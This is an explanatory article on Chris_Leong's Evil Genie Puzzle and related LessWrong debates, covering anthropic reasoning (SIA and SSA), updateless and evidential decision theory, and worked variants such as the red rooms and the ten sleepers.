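# The Evil Genie Puzzle: copies, threats and updateless reasoning

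## The genie's offer and the ideas behind it

The Evil Genie Puzzle is a problem in decision theory, the study of how agents should choose. Chris_Leong posted it on 25 July 2018 on LessWrong, a forum where members often discuss rationality and decision theory. A genie offers you a choice between a perfect life and being pelted with eggs. It has already predicted your answer. If it predicted that you would ask for the perfect life, it made copies of you who now face the same offer, and you cannot tell whether you are one of them.

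Problems like this usually fall under anthropics, which concerns what to believe or do when you are unsure which of several people you are. A participant in a later LessWrong discussion, *Would solving logical counterfactuals solve anthropics*, was not certain that "Evil Genie problems" belong there and thought they might form their own class. The doubt has some basis, because your own wish determines how many people there are through the genie's forecast, while in most anthropic problems a coin or something else outside your control determines the number.

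### The terms of the offer

In this puzzle, a copy is a person with the same mind, memories and evidence as you, facing the same choice. (Chris_Leong and the other commenters say "clone".) The genie is a perfect predictor, so its forecast of your choice is always right. If it foresees that you will wish for eggs, it makes no copies, and you are the only person who hears the offer. If it foresees that you will wish for the perfect life, it makes the copies before anyone has wished for anything. Chris_Leong says in the comments that the prediction is not strictly necessary, but it allows the copies to exist while the original is still deciding.

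The number of copies has to be large. Discussing a variant of the puzzle, Chris_Leong says that someone who has wished for the perfect life is "overwhelmingly likely" to be a copy, which would not be true if there were only a handful of copies. Let N be the number of copies, which can be as large as you like. Either one person stands before a genie or N + 1 people do.

The original gets whatever they ask for. We need an assumption about what a copy gets, so we will suppose that a copy who asks for the perfect life ends up with something much worse than eggs. Chris_Leong's comments require roughly this assumption, since they treat a copy as having reason to regret the wish. An original who settles for eggs also has something to regret. The argument doesn't depend on exactly how the copy suffers.

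Copies exist only if the genie has foreseen the other wish. The forecast is never wrong, and a copy thinks exactly as the original does, so no copy ever wishes for eggs. For comparison, one can assume that a copy who wished for eggs would simply get them, but the rules exclude this situation. This oddity comes up again in the later discussion of anthropics. In a case like the genie's, you might find that choosing differently would have contradicted your own existence, which makes it hard to say what the other choice would have been worth to you.

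The genie is evil, but it does not threaten anyone in the ordinary sense. A blackmailer attaches harm to one of your options because he wants you to take the other. This genie sets terms and carries them out, but nothing in the puzzle suggests that it wants you to choose the eggs or gains anything if you do. Its terms still resemble a threat, since one wish brings suffering to people like you and the other does not, and a genie with a stake in the outcome could use them as one.

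### The harder problems it was meant to simplify

Chris_Leong began with a problem called Counterfactual Mugging, but found it confusing and stepped back to a version of another problem, Parfit's Hitchhiker. "But even that was too hard", Chris_Leong wrote, so the genie puzzle came next, as something simpler to practise on.

In Parfit's Hitchhiker, you are dying in a desert, and a driver will take you to town only if he predicts that you will pay him once you arrive. By then you will be safe and gain nothing by paying, but if the driver predicts that you will refuse for that reason, he will leave you in the desert.

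In Counterfactual Mugging, a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks you for money. If it lands heads, the predictor gives you a much larger sum, provided it predicts that you would have paid on tails. You know the coin has landed tails and must decide whether to pay.

Chris_Leong was troubled by a version of the hitchhiker problem in which the driver is imperfect and occasionally picks up someone who will not pay. Chris_Leong models this with 100 possible worlds. In worlds 1 to 99 the driver predicts perfectly, and in world 100 he picks up everybody. If you are the sort of person who never pays and you find yourself in town, you know you are in world 100, because in every other world the driver left you in the desert. If you are the sort who always pays, you could be in any of the 100 worlds.

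So the range of people you might be depends on what you are about to do. Chris_Leong wanted to isolate this difficulty, and the genie's offer does so with almost no other complications. It has no imperfect driver or numbered worlds, only one person or N + 1 people, depending on the wish.

### Who you might be

A case in which your choice plays no part shows why the number of people matters. Someone tosses a fair coin. On heads they create one person, and on tails two, all in identical rooms. You wake up in one of these rooms and know the rules. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

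Updating means revising your probabilities based on what you observe, then choosing the best act according to the revised probabilities. People disagree about what you have observed in this puzzle, and there are two competing rules for how to update.

The self-indication assumption (SIA) weights each possible world by the number of people in it who have your evidence. Before this weighting, heads and tails each have probability 1/2. The heads world contains one person with your evidence and the tails world contains two, so their weights are 1/2 × 1 = 1/2 and 1/2 × 2 = 1. Heads has a third of the total weight, so its probability is 1/3.

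Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were a random member of your reference class within each possible world. Your reference class is the set of people you count as someone you might be. If it contains only the people in these rooms, a random member is certain to have your evidence, whether the coin landed heads or tails. Waking up is therefore no evidence about the coin, and the probability of heads stays at 1/2.

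The more people tails creates, the more the two rules differ. If tails creates a million people instead of two, SIA gives heads a probability of about one in a million, while SSA still gives it one half.

SSA's answer also depends on who is in the reference class. Suppose we add a bystander to the case of the coin that creates one person or two. The bystander exists however the coin lands, and sits in a room of a different colour. If you count the bystander as someone you might have been, a random draw from the class yields a person with your evidence half the time on heads and two-thirds of the time on tails. The probability of heads is then (1/2 × 1/2) / (1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 2/3), which is 3/7. Under SIA, adding the bystander doesn't change the probability, because the bystander doesn't share your evidence.

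There is no agreed way to choose the class. *Would solving logical counterfactuals solve anthropics* opens by asking whether it should include all agents, all humans, or all humans who understand decision theory. One participant proposes a "natural" class of everyone who asks the question at issue. Others object that this boundary is too vague, since it is unclear whether someone who considers a slightly different question counts. They also object that many people who ask the question have no idea how to answer it, so their reasoning has no connection with yours. Another participant holds that from the first-person point of view you are the only member of your class, and that larger classes appear only when you describe the situation as an outsider would.

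The genie makes this worse because the list of people you might be changes with the wish you are considering. In the coin case, you can at least start with a fixed list of people in each possible world.

### Choosing a policy

Updateless decision theory (UDT) is the view that you should act on the policy that looked best before you learned anything about your own situation. A policy is a full plan for what to do after each possible observation. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski writes it as a function π : O → A, where O is the set of possible observations and A is the set of actions. After an observation o, the policy must pick one of the actions available there. If there are two possible observations and three actions available after each, there are nine policies.

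The wiki entry *Updateless Decision Theory* on the Alignment Forum describes the best agent as the one with the best mapping from observations to actions, judged across a probability distribution over whole histories of the world. The comments under the genie post contain a more practical recipe, due to a commenter who was defending UDT:

1. List every policy you might have.
2. For each policy, imagine that all instances of you follow it, and work out the resulting course of events, or the probabilities of the different courses it might take.
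3. Find all the people in it whose welfare you care about.
4. Add up their welfare, or average it. Adding corresponds to SIA and averaging to SSA.
5. Choose the policy with the best result, and do what it prescribes for the observation you have in fact made.

We can apply the recipe to the hitchhiker with the imperfect driver. The two policies that matter are paying and refusing. Each possible course of events contains one person you care about, so adding and averaging give the same result. A person who pays always reaches town, while a person who refuses dies 99 times in 100 and gets a free ride once. If survival is worth V to you and the fare is f, paying is worth V − f and refusing is worth 0.01V. You should therefore pay whenever the fare is less than 99 per cent of what your life is worth to you, even though you are already in town when you decide, because the calculation doesn't use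 that fact.

The same reasoning applies to Counterfactual Mugging. With a prize B on heads and a payment f on tails, the policy of paying is worth (B − f)/2 and the policy of refusing is worth nothing. A follower of UDT therefore pays whenever the prize is larger than the payment, even after seeing the coin land tails, whereas someone who updates on tails sees only a loss of f.

Chris_Leong was not convinced by this. After the toss you have information that you lacked before it, so why should you act as your earlier self would have wished? And if you must consider how the coin might have landed, why not also consider a world in which the predictor rewards people who refuse to pay? One can answer that the rules of the problem give that second world no probability before the toss, but this assumes that you should act on the view from before the toss, which is what Chris_Leong was questioning.

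The usual argument for the earlier view is based on stability. According to the LessWrong wiki entry *Updateless Decision Theory*, the theory is meant to avoid dynamic inconsistency, which is having desires that conflict over time, as when a person sets an alarm and then keeps pressing snooze. The commenter who supplied the recipe made a similar point about artificial agents, for which researchers first developed this line of work. The commenter argued that an agent that expected to face counterfactual muggings and could rewrite itself would turn itself into one that pays, and thought it more sensible to study that agent from the start. Chris_Leong replied that a problem can also be worth studying as practice in thinking clearly.

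UDT has a further advantage when several copies must act together. *Would solving logical counterfactuals solve anthropics* contrasts "local" reasoning, which starts from the information you have now, with UDT's "global" view, which takes in every state of information you might have been in. Its example is a stag hunt, a game in which two hunters do best if both hunt the stag, but a hunter who goes after it alone gets nothing, and a rabbit is a small but certain catch. If the hunters are identical copies, a local reasoner who expects the other to settle for a rabbit will do the same, and the expectation comes true. A follower of UDT compares the policy of both hunting the stag with that of both hunting rabbits, and picks the stag.

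The choice between adding and averaging in step 4 can reverse the answer. Suppose that with probability 1/4 someone makes eight copies of you, and otherwise makes none. Everyone wakes up in an identical room and must choose between a dollar if the copies exist and a dollar if they do not. If you add, the first bet is worth 1/4 × $9 = $2.25 and the second is worth 3/4 × $1 = $0.75. If you average, the first is worth $0.25 and the second $0.75. Both calculations use the same reference class, so the choice of class does not determine how to combine its members' welfare.

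Step 3 also has a gap, because the recipe assumes you already know whom you care about. Chris_Leong complained that the formal statements of UDT do not help, since they start from a utility function that assigns a number to the history of a set of programs and do not say how to calculate that number. The defender of UDT accepted that the theory is neutral on this point. You supply a weight of caring for each person, from 0 (their welfare counts for nothing in your decision) to 1 (it counts as much as your own), and the recipe gives the best policy for those weights. Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic Decision Theory*, likewise found that agents reach different decisions depending on whether they are selfish or altruistic towards one another.

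In another LessWrong discussion, *Decision theory with f ed up reference classes*, one participant objects that nobody can apply UDT without knowing which agents to include in the reference class. Another suggests that two agents belong to the same class if their aims agree completely or if they descend from a common original. The copies in the genie's puzzle would meet the second condition even if their aims differed.

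They also all see a genie make the same offer, and they choose between the same two wishes. The Evil Genie Puzzle therefore has only two possible policies. Either everyone who hears the offer asks for the perfect life, or everyone asks for eggs.

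## What to wish for, and why either wish can be regretted

The puzzle doesn't specify how good the perfect life is or how badly a copy suffers, so the numbers here are only illustrative. Suppose a perfect life is worth +1,000 to whoever gets it, being pelted with eggs is worth −1, and the fate of a copy who asks for the perfect life is worth −100. If the genie foresees a wish for the perfect life, it makes 1,000 copies.

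### Comparing the two policies

If everyone who hears the offer asks for eggs, only one person hears it, and total welfare is −1. If everyone asks for the perfect life, the original gains 1,000 and each copy loses 100, so the total is 1,000 − 1,000 × 100 = −99,000, and the average over 1,001 people is about −98.9. A follower of UDT who cares about the copies as much as about the original therefore asks for eggs, whether they add up welfare or average it.

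With N copies, the perfect-life policy totals 1,000 − 100N and averages (1,000 − 100N)/(N + 1). At ten copies both are 0, which is still better than the −1 for eggs. An eleventh copy lowers the total to −100 and the average to about −8.3, so eggs become the better policy by either measure.

Adding and averaging agree here because the eggs are worth almost nothing, but they can disagree badly. In *Decision theory with f ed up reference classes*, where Chris_Leong returned to the puzzle, a "Dilution Genie" offers you $1,000,001 or $10. If it foresees that you will take the larger sum, it makes 999,999 copies of you, who make the same choice and get $1 each. Taking the larger sum then yields $2,000,000 in total but only $2 per person, so adding favors the larger sum and averaging favors the $10.

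Someone who counts only the original's welfare compares +1,000 with −1 and asks for the perfect life, however many copies suffer for it. Very little concern for the copies changes this choice. If there are 1,000 copies, giving each one's welfare a weight just above 0.01 brings the total for the perfect life below −1.

### Updating before you wish

Suppose someone updates, cares only about their own fate, and treats the forecast as fixed because the genie has already made it. If p is their probability of being the original, wishing for the perfect life is worth 1,000p − 100(1 − p), or 1,100p − 100. If a copy who wished for eggs would get them, eggs are worth −1 to the original and copies alike, so the perfect life is the better wish whenever p is above 99/1,100, or 9 per cent.

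But p depends on what they decide, so whichever wish they settle on, the other then looks better. If they settle on eggs, the genie foresaw this and made no copies, so they must be the original. With p at 1, the perfect life looks better by 1,001. If they then switch to the perfect life, the genie foresaw that too and made copies, so p is 1/1,001, or about 0.1 per cent, and eggs look better by almost 98.

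While they are undecided, which wish looks better depends on how they update. Suppose they think they are equally likely to make either wish, and their reference class contains only people who hear the offer. Under SSA, they are certainly the original if they wish for eggs and almost certainly a copy if they wish for the perfect life, so p is just over 50 per cent and the perfect life looks better. Under SIA, the possibility with 1,001 people gets 1,001 times the weight of the other, so p is 1/501, or about 0.2 per cent, and eggs look better.

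But followers of either rule can't settle on a wish. A follower of SSA wants to change their wish once they are about 91 per cent sure they will ask for the perfect life, and a follower of SIA does once they are about 99 per cent sure they will ask for eggs.

The pattern resembles Death in Damascus, which the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper discussed in 1978. Death will come for you tomorrow in whichever city he has predicted you will be. You can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo. Once you decide to flee, you have strong reason to think Death is waiting in Aleppo and to wish you were staying, and deciding to stay likewise gives you reason to wish you were fleeing. Both choices lead to death, whereas in the genie's case one decision leads to −1 and the other to an expected −98.9.

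That difference matters if you stop holding the forecast fixed. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), you judge each act by what you would expect if you learned you had chosen it. If you learned you had asked for the perfect life, you would conclude that you were one of 1,001 people, with an expected value of −98.9. If you learned you had asked for eggs, you would expect −1. So a follower of EDT asks for eggs even if they update and are entirely selfish. Whether they use SIA or SSA makes no difference, because they know the number of people once they take the wish as given.

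### The no-win argument

Chris_Leong's complaint, which also applies to followers of EDT and UDT, is that you regret either wish once you have locked in your decision but have not yet seen the result. If you asked for the perfect life, you are almost certainly a copy and should expect to suffer. If you asked for eggs, you know that you are the original and could have had the perfect life.

An original who cares about their copies has little reason to regret putting up with some eggs, because the other wish would have harmed 1,000 people with the same mind and memories. To remove this reason, Chris_Leong replaces the copies with semi-clones, who decide as you do but have different memories. *Decision theory with f ed up reference classes* suggests changing the country a semi-clone grew up in, their taste in ice cream and their general personality. If you would still feel some loyalty to such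 people, you can imagine that they teamed up to murder your family.

Semi-clones can normally tell that they are not you. If they could do so here, you would know before wishing that you were the original. The argument therefore works only if no one knows who they are while deciding. A selfish person then seems to have no good wish to make.

Does the regret survive the fact that the genie is never wrong? Only two of the four combinations of wish and forecast can occur.

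| | The genie foresaw eggs | The genie foresaw the perfect life |
|---|---|---|
| You wish for eggs | Original −1, no one else exists | Impossible |
| You wish for the perfect life | Impossible | Original +1,000, each of the 1,000 others −100 |

An original who wished for eggs could not have had the harmless perfect life they may now picture, because wishing for that life would have changed the forecast, and 1,000 others would have heard the offer too. But the original would still have received the perfect life, and would have been better off if the others are semi-clones the original cares nothing about.

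The original regrets the outcome, but that doesn't mean they made a mistake. They know that they are the original only because they decided on eggs. If they had been leaning towards the perfect life, they could not have been sure of this, and the odds would have been 1,000 to 1 against their being the original. So they could not have used this knowledge to choose better.

A copy who has wished for the perfect life cannot reasonably wish to have had the eggs instead, because if the copy had wished for eggs, so would the original, and the copy would never have existed. But if not existing counts as 0, the copy can reasonably wish that the whole thing had never happened, since 0 is better than −100.

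The commenter who defended UDT in the original thread accepted that semi-clones make the problem harder, and compared such cases to the Prisoner's Dilemma. *On Functional Decision Theory*, a critique by the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, describes a version in which a woman called Twinky and her clone have been arrested. If both confess, each gets five years in prison, and if both stay silent, each gets one. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten years. Neither cares about the other. Whatever the other does, each does better by confessing, although both would rather they both stayed silent than both confessed.

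A Nash equilibrium is an arrangement in which nobody can gain by changing only their own choice. According to the LessWrong post *UDT as a Nash Equilibrium*, "everyone follows UDT" is a Nash equilibrium when all players have the same utility function, and it gives everyone the highest expected utility possible. The post excludes the Prisoner's Dilemma, because the two prisoners value the same outcome differently.

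Selfish people in front of the genie are worse off than the prisoners in one respect. Joint confession is stable, but neither wish is an equilibrium when everyone makes it. If the forecast is held fixed, the lone person who wished for eggs would gain by switching, and anyone in the crowd who wished for the perfect life would gain in expectation by switching.

Chris_Leong tried several ways of averaging. One averages, for each option, over the people who would hear the offer if you chose it. Another compares options in pairs and averages over everyone who would hear the offer under either option, counting a person as 0 under an option where they don't exist. Eggs are the better wish under both methods in the Evil Genie puzzle. With the illustrative values, eggs score −1 by the first method and about −0.001 by the second, against −98.9 for the perfect life.

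The pairwise rule has another problem with more than two options. Chris_Leong constructs a case with seven copies and three options in which B beats A, C beats B and A beats C.

Since none of these rules removes the regret, Chris_Leong leaned towards saying that there is no best decision unless the set of people you might be is the same whichever option you choose. You could also avoid the problem by caring about everyone's future experiences as much as your own, though Chris_Leong called this a radical shift for most people. For the genie's offer, giving up on a best decision seems premature, because the two wishes that can actually occur have very different results for the people who make them, and the regret of an original covered in eggs does not change that.

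### Whether to act as you would have bound yourself

In the hitchhiker problem with an imperfect driver, by contrast, anyone who reaches town will be content with either decision, even though refusers get there only 1 per cent of the time. A refuser knows that the driver would have picked them up anyway, so they have kept both their life and their money. A payer thinks there was only a 1 per cent chance that the driver would have picked them up if they were going to refuse, and considers the fare well spent. In Chris_Leong's version, a payer might have regrets only after a week, when passengers learn whether the driver would have picked them up anyway.

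Paying may also seem right because the driver has earned his fare. To remove this impression, Chris_Leong imagines that the driver rescues your whole family and then demands the execution of a random half of them. There is no obvious reason not to outwit such a driver if you could.

Participants in the thread disagreed about which hitchhikers to count. Chris_Leong suggested that a refuser in town might care only about the hitchhiker whom the driver always picks up, because that is the only one they could be. The defender of UDT replied that an updateless agent cares about everyone who, before any observation, they might have turned out to be, including those who die in the desert.

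The defender again argued mainly that you should act as you would have bound yourself to act, and this argument extends to copies. Suppose someone makes two copies of you and asks one to pay ten dollars so that the other can have a million. Before the copying, you would have bound yourself to agree, so the copy asked to pay should agree. Chris_Leong's doubt about setting aside new information applies here too.

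The hitchhiker figures do not remove the doubt. They show that it is better to be a person who pays, but the passenger in town can no longer affect whether the driver stopped. A disposition can benefit someone even if not every act that follows from it is rational. In Schwarz's example, Twinky and her clone would serve one year instead of five if they were irrational and stayed silent, but Schwarz still holds that confessing is the rational choice.

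*Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* keeps the recommendation to pay but drops the claim about rationality. In this account, you pay to cooperate with your past self, which is a separate consideration from decision theory. Chris_Leong could still ask why a past self with less information deserves that cooperation.

In the genie's case, it isn't clear which wish you would have bound yourself to make. A selfish person could bind themselves the day before the genie arrives, when no copies exist. If they expect to be the original whatever happens, they will bind themselves to wishing for the perfect life, regardless of what happens to the copies. If they think they are equally likely to wake up as the original or as any one of the copies, they will bind themselves to wishing for eggs. So the argument from binding yourself supports wishing for eggs only if the earlier self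 cares about the copies or thinks it might become one.

### DiGiovanni's defence of updating

DiGiovanni (2024), in *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, argues that you should commit yourself beforehand if you can and it helps. If you have made no commitment, you should update and then do what looks best given your updated beliefs. In Counterfactual Mugging, you would therefore pay if you had the chance to commit before the toss, but may refuse if you first meet the problem after the coin has landed.

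The main objection that DiGiovanni answers is a pair of bets that guarantees a loss, which he takes from Briggs. On Sunday some scientists toss a fair coin and put a woman called Beauty to sleep. On heads they wake her on Monday, and on tails on both Monday and Tuesday, and she cannot tell the awakenings apart. Before she sleeps, they offer her a bet that pays $17 on heads and costs $14 on tails. At each awakening they offer one that costs $19 on heads and pays $6 on tails. (DiGiovanni states the bets with a small unspecified amount, here set at one dollar.)

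The Sunday bet is worth $1.50 on average. When Beauty wakes, she uses SIA to assign tails a probability of 2/3. Because she follows EDT, she also reasons that if she accepts now, she accepts at every awakening, so tails would bring her $12. She therefore values the second bet at 1/3 × (−$19) + 2/3 × $12, or about $1.67. She takes both bets and loses $2 however the coin lands.

DiGiovanni replies that this does not make Beauty exploitable if she can plan ahead. If she can commit on Sunday, she will see that the bets lose money together and commit to taking only the first. If she cannot, she wakes up with good reason to think tails more likely, and he sees no reason for her to decide as though it were still Sunday, since the world in which the coin landed the other way does not exist.

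He also argues that refusing to update can go wrong by the same standard. Ten people enter a room and a coin is tossed. If it lands heads, one of them, chosen at random, gets a red jacket, and if it lands tails, all ten do. Everyone in a red jacket may take a bet that pays, say, $2 on heads and costs $1 on tails. A selfish person who does not update on their own jacket gives heads a probability of 1/2, so the bet looks worth 50 cents. But before the toss, they had a 5 per cent chance of winning the $2 and a 50 per cent chance of losing the $1, so a plan to take the bet if given a red jacket would lose them 40 cents on average.

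Under DiGiovanni's advice, a selfish person who expects to remain the original should commit in advance to the perfect life. Oddly, without a commitment, the same person should ask for eggs, because the perfect life has an expected value of −98.9 under EDT. DiGiovanni may not face this reversal. In the comments he says, tentatively, that if someone copied him he would find himself living one of the resulting lives, with nothing to explain which. Anyone who thinks this before the genie arrives has reason to commit to eggs.

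One commenter objected that agents who can rewrite themselves will often choose to become updateless, so eventually almost nobody will update. The commenter thought it would be strange if the correct way to reason were one that hardly anybody used. DiGiovanni replied that those agents do not update because their predecessors committed them not to, and that he is under no such commitment.

The commenter then asked how far back a commitment could reach. If DiGiovanni decided to be updateless from the standpoint of his beliefs in 2024, he might notice that he would have made the same resolution at fifteen if he had known about the idea, so why not act as if he had? DiGiovanni said that this would correct a mistake only from a hypothetical earlier self's point of view, not from his own. Defenders of UDT face the same question. In *Decision theory with f ed up reference classes*, one of them suggests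 freezing your beliefs at some fixed past moment, but does not say which.

Another participant asked whether you would want your ten-year-old self to have had the power to bind you for life. The comparison favours Chris_Leong's side, since the older self knows more. It has less force in the genie's case, because the only thing you might learn before wishing is whether you are the original, and the rules prevent you from finding that out until you have decided.

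## Two variants: the red rooms and the ten sleepers

In the comments under the puzzle, Chris_Leong described a variant with a third option that nobody should take, and worried that its presence could change the choice between the other two. The commenter defending UDT replied, and later tried to reproduce the puzzle's oddity with ten ordinary people and no copies or predictor.

### The red rooms

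A hundred people sit in a hundred numbered rooms. Only the choice made in room 1 determines what everybody gets. A perfect predictor has foreseen that choice and painted the rooms to match.

| Choice in room 1 | Room 1 gets | Each of the other 99 gets | Total | Red rooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +100 | −10 | −890 | Room 1 only |
| B | +50 | 0 | +50 | Room 1 only |
| C | −1,000 | −1,000 | −100,000 | All |

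Under A and B, the other 99 people are semi-clones with their own memories. If the predictor foresees C, it overwrites those memories so that all 100 people become copies.

You are in a red room. If A and B are the only options, you must be in room 1, and a selfish person takes A. But once C is available, you can't work out which room you are in before you decide, because everyone would see red if the choice were C. Suppose your reference class is everyone who would see a red room under at least one of the options. Adding C then enlarges the class from one person to 100. Averaged over those 100 people, A is worth −8.9 and B is worth 0.5, so you switch to B.

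This is strange because C is the worst option for everyone. Nobody will choose it, so the other 99 people will never see a red room. Decision theorists often require that adding an option you reject does not reverse your preference between two others, a condition they call the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

The defender of UDT replied that C makes no difference, because choosing A leads to a total of −890 whether or not C is on the list. B is the better choice either way if all 100 people count equally.

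Chris_Leong then asked why someone who knows they are in room 1 should give up 50 for people they could never have been. The defender accepted that B was a sacrifice, but said that UDT does not demand it of everyone, since the answer depends on how much you care about the others. If each of the other 99 people has weight w, then A is worth 100 − 990w and B is worth 50, so B is better when w is above 50/990, or about 0.05. For example, A is worth 60.4 at a weight of 0.04, which is better than B, but only 40.6 at 0.06, which is worse. C is worth −1,000 − 99,000w, the lowest of the three at any weight from 0 to 1.

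The weight may also depend on the option. Suppose you care fully about exact copies and not at all about semi-clones. The other 99 people then count under C, which turns them into copies, but not under A or B. You compare 100 for A, 50 for B and −100,000 for C, and choose A, as you would if C didn't exist. Chris_Leong said that if UDT allows the same person to count under one option and not under another, the red rooms pose no problem for it. The red rooms were a test for theories that don't allow this.

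But letting the weights vary creates a problem. Suppose a fourth option, D, gives 101 to the person in room 1 and −10 to everyone else, and also harmlessly turns the others into copies. Nobody is worse off under D than under A, and the person in room 1 is better off. Someone who cares only about exact copies still rejects D, because the 99 losses now count and make D worth −889. Varying weights also permit the no-win argument about semi-clones, which is why Chris_Leong wanted the point settled.

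### The follow-up post on reference classes

Four weeks after the genie puzzle, Chris_Leong's follow-up post turned the worry about irrelevant options into an objection to a general rule. The rule averages each option's results over everyone who would face the choice under at least one option, counting people as 0 where they do not exist. Because this group stays fixed, the rule avoids the circular preferences that Chris_Leong had found when comparing options in pairs. It also gives an answer when an option leaves nobody to face the choice, which averaging separately for each option cannot do. In Parfit's Hitchhiker with a perfect driver, for example, no one who refuses to pay ever reaches town, so a separate average for refusing would have nobody to include.

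The fixed group fails in a case with a catastrophe button. Two people choose between A, which gives them an average of 3, and B, which gives them an average of 4. A third person would face the same choice only if someone were going to press the button, which would be a disaster for everyone. Nobody will press it, but its existence brings the third person into the group. The averages become 2 for A and −333 for B, which reverses the preference, a result Chris_Leong called absurd.

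A defender of UDT replied in the comments that if all three people exist anyway, you should count all three from the start, and the button then changes nothing. The defender thought trouble arises only when the reference class depends on what people observe. Chris_Leong did not see how to avoid that dependence, because when you do not know who you are, the people you might be are those who observe what you observe. Existing in the problem also does not seem enough to make someone count, since one of the three could be an ape and you might care only about humans.

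Chris_Leong thought the defender's doubts about semi-clones showed that UDT is underdefined. *SUDT*, a LessWrong post offering a simplified version of the theory, also calls UDT "somewhat underspecified". In the red rooms, at least, the only thing left unspecified is how much weight to give to caring.

The defender's proposed reference class, based on shared aims or a common original, also linked people through chains of such relations. Chris_Leong objected that in an infinite universe there will almost certainly be someone whose experiences match yours up to some moment and a stranger's after that. That person would link you to the stranger, and similar chains would put everyone in one class.

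The defender answered that the common origin must be certain, while admitting that this draws a sharp line between certainty and 99 per cent. Chris_Leong thought even a slight doubt about your past would then cause trouble. In Counterfactual Mugging, for example, you might be a Boltzmann brain, a brain formed by chance with false memories of seeing tails. Such a brain shares no origin with the people who really saw the coin land, so under this rule any chance of being one would be a reason not to pay. The defender had meant the rule only for simplified problems that state who descends from whom, and it still works for those.

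### Betting on eight extra copies

The defender also argued that a reference class specifies which people decide alike, but not how much each person's welfare counts. Alice and Bob might always decide alike, and both care ten times as much about Alice as about Bob. Chris_Leong replied that you can include this concern in each person's payoff and then treat them as selfish. If Alice's welfare is 1 and Bob's is 2, each gets a payoff of 10 × 1 + 2 = 12. This works, but only if you already know the factor of ten.

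In the bet on eight extra copies, the copies exist with probability 1/4. The first bet pays the original and each copy a dollar if the copies exist, and the second pays the original a dollar if they do not. The first bet is better if the original adds up the winnings, and the second is better if it averages them. For intermediate cases, the original can give each copy's dollar a weight of w. The first bet is then worth (1 + 8w)/4 and the second is worth 3/4, so the first is better when w is above 1/4. Two people with weights of 0.2 and 0.3 therefore choose different bets, even though they agree on who is in the class and how likely the copies are.

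Chris_Leong objected that SIA and SSA should recommend the same bets, because the extra people are counted in the probability under SIA and can be counted in the decision under SSA. Under SIA, the probability that the copies exist is (1/4 × 9)/(1/4 × 9 + 3/4 × 1), or 3/4, so a selfish person values the first bet at $0.75 and the second at $0.25. Under SSA, the probability stays at 1/4, but someone who adds up everyone's winnings values the bets at $2.25 and $0.75. Both people value the first bet at three times the second.

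The objection is right about these two bettors, but the second bettor has already decided to count every copy's dollar in full. A selfish follower of SSA, who counts only their own dollar, prefers the second bet. Chris_Leong later conceded that the reference class includes all the participants in either case.

An agent can also count the extra people twice. In an example from *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017), Beauty again sleeps through a coin toss. At each awakening she can choose Left, which pays 5 on heads, or Right, which pays 2 on tails. Before she sleeps, a plan to choose Left is worth 2.5 and a plan to choose Right is worth 1/2 × 2 × 2 = 2. Suppose that when she wakes she combines SIA with EDT, as she did with the earlier pair of bets. Left then looks worth 5/3 and Right looks worth 2/3 × 2 × 2 = 8/3, so she chooses Right. She has counted the second awakening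 once in the probability and again in the payoff.

Philosophers still disagree about what probability Beauty should give heads when she wakes. Ackermans (2026), in *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, argues against followers of David Lewis, who keep it at 1/2. If Beauty has dreams, her probability for heads should be 1/2 while she is dreaming and lower once she learns that someone has woken her. A follower of UDT can place the bet on the eight copies without settling this dispute, because UDT needs only the original chance of 1/4 and the weights.

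### The ten sleepers

The defender offered another variant, meant to reproduce the oddity of the genie's offer without copies, predictions or lost memories. An experimenter puts ten selfish people to sleep, wakes one at random and offers them two buttons. Button 1 gives that person a mild electric shock and ends the experiment. Button 2 gives them a candy bar, after which the experimenter wakes the other nine in separate rooms and offers them the same buttons. For these nine, button 1 does nothing and button 2 gives a shock. Everyone knows the rules in advance, but nobody who wakes can tell whether they are the first.

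Suppose the candy is worth +1 and a shock −1. If all ten plan to press button 1, each has a one in ten chance of waking first and getting a shock, so the expected value for each person is −0.1. If all ten plan to press button 2, each has a one in ten chance of getting the candy and a nine in ten chance of getting a shock, so the expected value is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8. The defender concluded that UDT recommends button 1, but admitted that it would be a little galling to be the only person offered the choice and take the shock.

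Neither plan is a Nash equilibrium. If the other nine will press button 1, switching to button 2 raises your prospects from −0.1 to +0.1, because you choose only if you wake first, and button 2 then gets you candy instead of a shock. If the other nine will press button 2, switching to button 1 raises your prospects from −0.8 to −0.1, because you avoid a shock whenever someone else wakes first.

Chris_Leong objected that the variant loses part of the genie puzzle. Unlike someone who wishes for eggs, a sleeper who presses button 1 does not learn that they are the first, because an unrelated person may have woken earlier and pressed button 2. If you think each of the others has an even chance of pressing button 2, on waking you should give yourself only about an 18 per cent chance of being first (0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5)). The sleepers must be something like semi-clones to restore the regret in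 the genie puzzle, and the defender agreed.

The defender's comparison with the Prisoner's Dilemma fits the plan of pressing button 1, which resembles joint silence in that everyone does fairly well but each person is tempted to do otherwise. It doesn't fit the plan of pressing button 2. A prisoner does better by confessing whatever the other prisoner does, but a sleeper's better button depends on what the others do. The sleepers' situation is more like Chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and each wants to keep going only if the other swerves.

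As in Chicken, the sleepers can reach a stable arrangement if they behave differently. If two press button 2 and eight press button 1, each of the two has a one in ten chance of candy and a one in ten chance of a shock. Their expected payoff is 0, and switching would lower it to −0.1. Each of the eight has an expected payoff of −0.1, and switching would not change it. Semi-clones cannot split up this way because they all decide alike, but they can all use the same random device.

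Suppose everyone presses button 2 with probability q. Compared with pressing button 1, a selfish person who presses button 2 gains 2 if they are first (probability 0.1) and loses 1 if someone else was first and pressed button 2 (probability 0.9q). The expected gain and loss are equal when q is 2/9. Nobody then benefits from changing, and each person's expected payoff is −0.1, the same as if everyone pressed button 1.

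Someone who cared equally about all ten would also count the shocks others get because of their own candy. If they are first and press button 2, an average of 9q others then get a shock. This adds another 0.9q to the expected loss from pressing button 2, so the two buttons are equally good at q = 1/9, where each person's expected value is about −0.089. The best plan that all ten can share is therefore slightly better than always pressing button 1, but selfish people would not stick to it.

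### When everyone wants the same outcome

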